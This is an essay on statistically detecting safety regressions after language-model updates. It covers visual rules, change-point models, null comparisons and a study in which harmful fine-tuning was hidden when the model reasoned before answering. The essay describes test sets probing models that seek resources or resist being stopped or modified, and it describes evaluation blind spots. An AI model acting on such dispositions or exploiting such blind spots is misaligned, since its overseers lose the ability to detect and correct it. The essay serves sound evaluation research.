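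For the interleaved version of the invented data, a colleague would choose the run order at random, carry out the runs and plot the sixteen counts without labels. The person reading the plot, told only that the new version may be less safe, would pick the eight runs that seem to come from it. Counting the possible selections gives the chance of doing well by guessing.

| Runs of the new version correctly picked | Selections this good or better, out of 12,870 | p-value |
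|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| At least 7 of 8 | 65 | 0.005 |
| At least 6 of 8 | 849 | 0.066 |

A sensible reader would pick the seven highest counts correctly and then have to choose between the two runs with a count of 14, but either choice gives a significant result.

The false alarm rate of this procedure depends on the draw, not on the reader. Expert A had a false alarm rate above 40 per cent on simulated graphs, but in a masked test of an unchanged model would pick seven or more runs correctly only 0.5 per cent of the time. A poor reader can still miss real changes. Lanovaz and Primiani consider the method's main limitations to be this reliance on visual inspection and the work of applying it to large amounts of data.

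Masking adds little when the only question is whether one version's counts are higher, because the reader is judging by eye what the randomisation test already calculates. It is more useful for patterns that nobody defined beforehand, such as a new version that is usually as safe as the old one but occasionally has a very bad run. The reader must see only the graph, because someone who could read the responses might recognise the new version by its style, and a correct answer would then show only that the two versions write differently.

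If the developer can randomise only the timing of a single switch, a reader who picks the right moment out of 11 gets a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Picking the right moment in two separate experiments would lower the p-value to 1/121, or 0.008.

### Statistical models of a single series

A developer who has only a non-randomised AB series can try to model its autocorrelation instead. Natesan Batley, Nandakumar and colleagues (2021) compare two such methods in *Comparing the Bayesian Unknown Change-Point Model and Simulation Modeling Analysis*.

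Simulation modelling analysis is a parametric bootstrap, meaning that it generates simulated data from a model fitted to the observed data. It first calculates the correlation between phase and outcome, which is 0.84 in the invented data, and estimates the autocorrelation. It then generates thousands of random series with the same phase lengths and autocorrelation but no effect. The p-value is the share of these series with a correlation at least as large as the observed one.

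The method is meant for series with fewer than 30 points per phase, but it makes no allowance for error in the estimated autocorrelation, which can be large in short series. Across all sixteen runs of the invented data, the correlation between neighbouring runs is 0.44, but nearly all of that comes from the jump at the update. After subtracting each phase's mean, it is about −0.6. A simulation based on the first number would produce long chance swings, and one based on the second would produce hardly any. If the rise were less clear, the choice between these two estimates could alone determine the test's result.

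The program also offers several tests at once. In a study of preschool children with autism, it gave a p-value of 0.06 for a change in level and 0.02 for a change in slope. A researcher who reported only the slope result would have a significant finding. Natesan Batley and colleagues add that the method cannot estimate a delayed effect and that nobody knows how well it works on counts. The second limitation matters here because most safety data are counts.

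The Bayesian unknown change-point model treats all the runs as one series whose level changes once, at an unknown moment, and calculates from the data how likely the change is to have happened at each moment. If the most likely moment is when the update took place, and the others are much less likely, the effect was immediate.

A simplified version of the model assumes independent errors and treats the eleven moments as equally likely beforehand. For the invented data, it gives a probability of 77 per cent that the change came right after run 8 and 17 per cent that it came one run later. In the other series described earlier, the counts stayed at 11 or 12 for four runs after the update and then jumped to 21, and the model would place the change after run 12.

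The full model also estimates the autocorrelation and gives a range of credible values for the size of the effect. Like an equivalence test, it can support the conclusion that the effect is too small to matter. It requires prior assumptions about the levels, the spread and the autocorrelation. With few data points, these assumptions strongly influence the result, particularly the estimate of spread, and different priors that all look neutral can lead to different conclusions. The standard version also assumes bell-shaped errors, which fits counts around 12 tolerably well but not a behaviour that occurs once in several runs. Because the model always includes a change, the developer has to look at the estimated size of the effect, not just the most probable date of the change.

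Adding slopes makes the problem worse, because a slow drift and strong autocorrelation look almost the same over eight points. A model that estimates both may get both wrong. *Accurate models vs. accurate estimates* (2021) notes that autocorrelation also distorts the older regression test, in which the analyst fits a line to each phase and compares levels and slopes.

Mixed models treat prompts, sessions and runs as random draws, each with its own spread, so they suit data with many prompts and several sessions. But they cannot separate the effect of the update from the effect of the session if each version was tested in a single, separate session.

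A mixed model can also use data from other subjects, such as earlier updates of the same AI model. Daza describes this as partial pooling, in which all subjects share a common structure but keep individual terms, and asks how it affects the quality of conclusions about the individual. Pooling pulls unusual results towards the average. If the last ten updates were harmless, the estimated effect of a harmful eleventh would be smaller than its own data suggest. This makes estimates from a short series more stable, but it is undesirable in a safety check.

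## Measuring a rule's errors with runs where nothing changed

Most error rates for visual rules come from simulated graphs, because nobody can be sure that a child's or patient's behaviour stayed the same. Simulating the graphs requires guessing how much real data vary, drift and cluster. The developer of a language model has less need to guess, because they can collect more runs at any time with the weights fixed. Any change that a rule reports between two sets of these runs is a false alarm. Parikh writes that models are "easier to recruit and schedule than people", and his tests of models outside agent programs cost a median of three cents per model.

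A null comparison compares two groups of runs from one unchanged model. Software companies do this with groups of users and call it an A/A test. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) reports one on a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users. Ren and Ahn split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures, such as the share of failed answers. Both halves used the same agent, so every reported difference was false. With seven independent tests at the threshold they used, at least one false alarm should occur in about 28 per cent of splits. When they treated every exchange as independent, at least one occurred in 98 per cent, because a few heavy users could shift a rate. They then kept each user's exchanges together and set new thresholds on half of the splits. On the other half of the splits, the false alarm rate was 4.5 per cent.

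### Copying the real comparison

To build a null comparison for the invented data, the developer first fixes the rule, including the number of runs and the direction of change that counts. The developer then runs the old version sixteen times on the same 100 prompts, pretends that an update took place after the eighth run, and records the rule's result. Each further null comparison needs sixteen new runs, because if all the comparisons shared one baseline that happened to be low, they would all tend to show a rise.

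The prompts must be the same because identical models differ less when they all face the same easy and hard prompts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that four small models' refusal rates on one set of harmful requests spanned 8 percentage points. A calculation that ignored the shared prompts gave a p-value of 0.12, meaning the spread could be due to chance. When they allowed for the shared prompts, the p-value was 0.03.

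Server conditions and time gaps matter at least as much. If the real comparison ran phase A in one server session and phase B in another a day later, the null comparison needs the same change of session and the same one-day gap. Suppose, as before, that the average count varies between sessions with a standard deviation of two unsafe responses, and that runs within a session vary as in the invented baseline. The table shows how often two methods would report a rise when the model had not changed. The visual rule is the conservative dual-criteria rule using only its level line.

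| Method | Both phases in one session | Each phase in its own session |
|---|---|---|
| Level line, at least 7 of 8 points above it | 3% | 27% |
| One-sided t-test on run totals | 5% | 31% |

A developer who collected all the null runs in one afternoon would see only the first column and trust both methods far too much.

The procedure for installing an update can also cause a false alarm. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, checked for such faults. A compressed copy of the tested model drafted the words, and the full model accepted or replaced them under a rule that mathematically guarantees the same distribution of outputs as the full model alone. Any difference in quality therefore had to come from chance or a fault in the experiment. The check exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.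 A developer can run a similar check by reinstalling the old weights through the update procedure and treating them as the new version.

The judge needs its own check if a provider can change it without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeatedly used the current judge to rescore 200 fixed responses that people had already labelled. Changes in the tested model can't affect those scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed.

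Some conditions that look unchanged do change. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), dialogues meant to stay stable deteriorated on their own, and for one measure, most settings had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5 per cent. The same could happen with an agent that keeps notes, so the developer should restore its starting state before each run or let the notes build up equally in the null and real comparisons.

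People who judge the graphs should again see null and real comparisons mixed together, without labels. For an automatic rule, the equivalent precaution is to choose its threshold on one set of null comparisons and count its false alarms on another, as Ren and Ahn did.

### How many null comparisons are enough

If a rule raises no false alarms in 40 independent null comparisons, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 comparisons without a false alarm. The calculation is the same as for a safety test without failures.

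Forty comparisons are more useful for exposing a bad rule than for measuring its false alarm rate precisely. A rule with a 20 per cent false alarm rate would give two or fewer false alarms less than 1 per cent of the time. A rule with a 10 per cent rate would do so 22 per cent of the time, so it could easily be mistaken for a 5 per cent rule. Measuring a rate near 5 per cent to within two percentage points takes about 450 comparisons.

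Splitting the same data thousands of times doesn't produce thousands of independent comparisons. Ren and Ahn took all 4,000 of their splits from one period of use and deliberately avoided comparing earlier data with later data, so their 4.5 per cent figure doesn't cover comparisons between one week and the next.

Null comparisons can also replace a formula for the p-value. If the rise after the update is larger than in all 40 null comparisons, the one-sided p-value is 1/41, or 0.024. This works for any measure of change, even a rater's score for how convincing a graph looks, as long as the null comparisons differ from the real one only in having no update.

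### Adding changes of known size

A rule that always returns "no change" has no false alarms, so the developer has to measure power as well. Li tested methods for monitoring a judge on two data sets. A common one, which repeats a z-test on recent scores whenever a new score arrives, gave false alarms in 75 and 67 per cent of the streams where nothing had changed. Another method, with a threshold that Li set on unchanged streams, gave false alarms in 8 and 3 per cent. But it detected a real change of judge version in 8 and 40 per cent of streams, so on the first data set its alarms were no more common after the change than without one. Li's own method, which remains valid however often someone checks it, had a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent and detected the same change in 97 and 83 per cent of streams.

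Two rules are easiest to compare when they have the same power. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a study of which steps in a model's written reasoning matter, tested two methods on flat series and series with one known jump. One method searched each whole series for a jump, while the other ran a z-test at every step. When loosened enough to find as many jumps as the first method, the z-test gave false alarms on 46 to 53 per cent of flat series.

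A developer can create a change of known size by editing saved responses. Ren and Ahn blanked out answers or inserted unwanted text for half of the users, at increasing rates, and repeated each test 300 times. The failure rate had to almost double, rising 3.2 percentage points from a base of 3.6 per cent, before the method detected the change 80 per cent of the time. For users having to repeat a request, the smallest detectable rise was 18.1 points. Ren and Ahn placed the faults at random and concede that real faults may cluster, which would probably make them harder to detect.

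Altering the model itself is more realistic, but the size of the change is harder to know in advance. Kaplan's study of output quality included two shortcuts that had lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale in earlier tests. Both losses were about twice as large in the study, which used harder prompts and sampled the model's words at random. The developer should therefore measure the size of a deliberate change in a large separate sample.

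Simulation is still a useful first step. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated each of its main statistics with no effect and with a planted effect before running any model. This can catch a faulty formula with little compute, but it can't reveal dependence that nobody thought to simulate.

Error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History* developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. On Llama-3 70B, one rule raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 dialogues with a real change, but also in 6 of the 12 without one. On Gemma 3 12B, the same rule raised an alarm in 16 of the 18 and 3 of the 12. A developer who moves to a new model family should repeat the comparisons between runs where nothing changed.

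### Kaplan's test of two small models

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October, Kaplan (2026) used a safety test to make null comparisons, where nothing had changed, and to measure the effect of deliberate changes. The study used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Another thirty tested whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. Each of these 60 questions had six wordings. The test also included 35 harmful requests, each with one wording.

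Each model configuration answered every prompt twice, and another language model classified the answers as aligned or not. Kaplan calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, and the design effect was as high as 3.0. The classifier contributed only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise in the self-interest comparisons, so adding questions would improve precision much more than improving the classifier.

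The null comparisons compare the two samples from each configuration. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons for self-interest, 1 of 40 for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. Two in 40 matches the expected 5 per cent, but is also compatible with true rates from about 0.6 to 17 per cent. Pooling the three sets gives 3 in 120, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 7 per cent if the comparisons are independent.

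Comparisons between server instances were less reassuring, with readings of the unmodified Qwen varying by up to about 3 percentage points. In one case the model seemed 2.8 points less aligned on self-interest than on the first instance, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6 points. That difference was significant by the usual standard, even though nobody had changed the model. It almost vanished when Kaplan excluded answers that took no position, often because the model had misunderstood the question. Part of the difference may therefore have come from how the classifier handled those answers.

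Kaplan also reported minimum detectable effects, which the table lists in percentage points for some of the comparisons. "Correct advice" and "75% harmful" describe the data Kaplan fine-tuned the model on.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful against correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct advice against unmodified | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
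| Llama: correct advice against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The 4.75-point rise in the invented data is above only one of these nine limits. The harmful requests, which most closely resemble ordinary safety tests, were the least sensitive set because there were only 35 of them and their results varied a lot.

### A change that reasoning hid

Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all to create changes of increasing strength. The baseline was a fine-tune on correct answers only, because even harmless fine-tuning can alter behaviour. This baseline fine-tuning lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

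The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers looked unchanged. Its 90 per cent interval for the change lay within 2.9 points of zero, so it would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. No graph or test of the answers given with reasoning on could have revealed this, and more runs with that setting would only have made the "no change" verdict more convincing. Null comparisons would not have helped either,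 because they measure errors only under the settings in which the developer runs them.

A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at 75 per cent harmful, the drop was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to hide some of the change, but that result is less certain. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2 per cent of replies, so as far as Kaplan could tell, the model was not hiding bad intentions behind good answers.

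One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to influence the answer again. Kaplan tested neither, and larger models may behave differently. Under either explanation, a developer needs a separate series of runs for each reasoning setting that users will encounter, because operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money.

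### The missing test of visual rules

No published study appears to have tested a visual rule on repeated safety runs of a language model. Kaplan's data can't be used for such a test because two samples per configuration give only two points per phase, and the What Works Clearinghouse panel wanted at least five.

Two studies come close. *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026) used four language models as subjects in a behavioural experiment. Each model chose between two opponents at rock–paper–scissors for 40 rounds, then the easier opponent became the harder one for another 40. All four models adapted slowly if the prompt had told them which opponent was weaker. The experiment measured how models respond to a change, not how reliably someone reading a graph would notice it. In *AI-Based Evaluation of Intervention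 Effects in Single-Case Designs*, Claude was the reader rather than the subject, and the graphs showed simulated data.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with one open model and the procedure above. They would collect 120 null series of sixteen runs on 100 prompts, starting a new server session between the eighth and ninth runs. In the second session of each series, they would also run a deliberately harmful fine-tune eight times. That comes to 2,880 runs, or 288,000 responses. If a rule gave false alarms in 6 of the 120 null series, its true false-alarm rate would probably be between 2 and 11 per cent.

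The researchers can build changes of any size by mixing in responses from the harmful runs. With reasoning off, Kaplan's fully harmful Qwen gave 43 points fewer aligned answers than the one trained on correct advice. If a similar gap held on the 100 prompts, replacing one response in nine would raise the unsafe rate by about 4.8 points, almost the same as in the invented data. Replacing responses at random would spread the change across prompts, while replacing every response to one prompt in nine would concentrate it in those prompts.

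Each method would then judge the same unlabelled series. The methods should include the conservative dual-criteria rule with and without its trend line, the support vector classifier, judgement by several trained people, a t-test on the run totals and a paired test by prompt. A second set of null series, with all sixteen runs in one session, would show how many false alarms came from the change of session.

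Large changes would probably not reveal a difference between the methods. If runs are independent and vary as much as in the invented baseline, both the level line and a one-sided t-test on the totals would almost always detect a rise of 4.75 unsafe responses within one session. For a rise of one response, the level line would detect it about 21 per cent of the time and the t-test about 30 per cent. The experiment would therefore need small changes as well as large ones. It would also need several models, since a rule may work on some models and not others.
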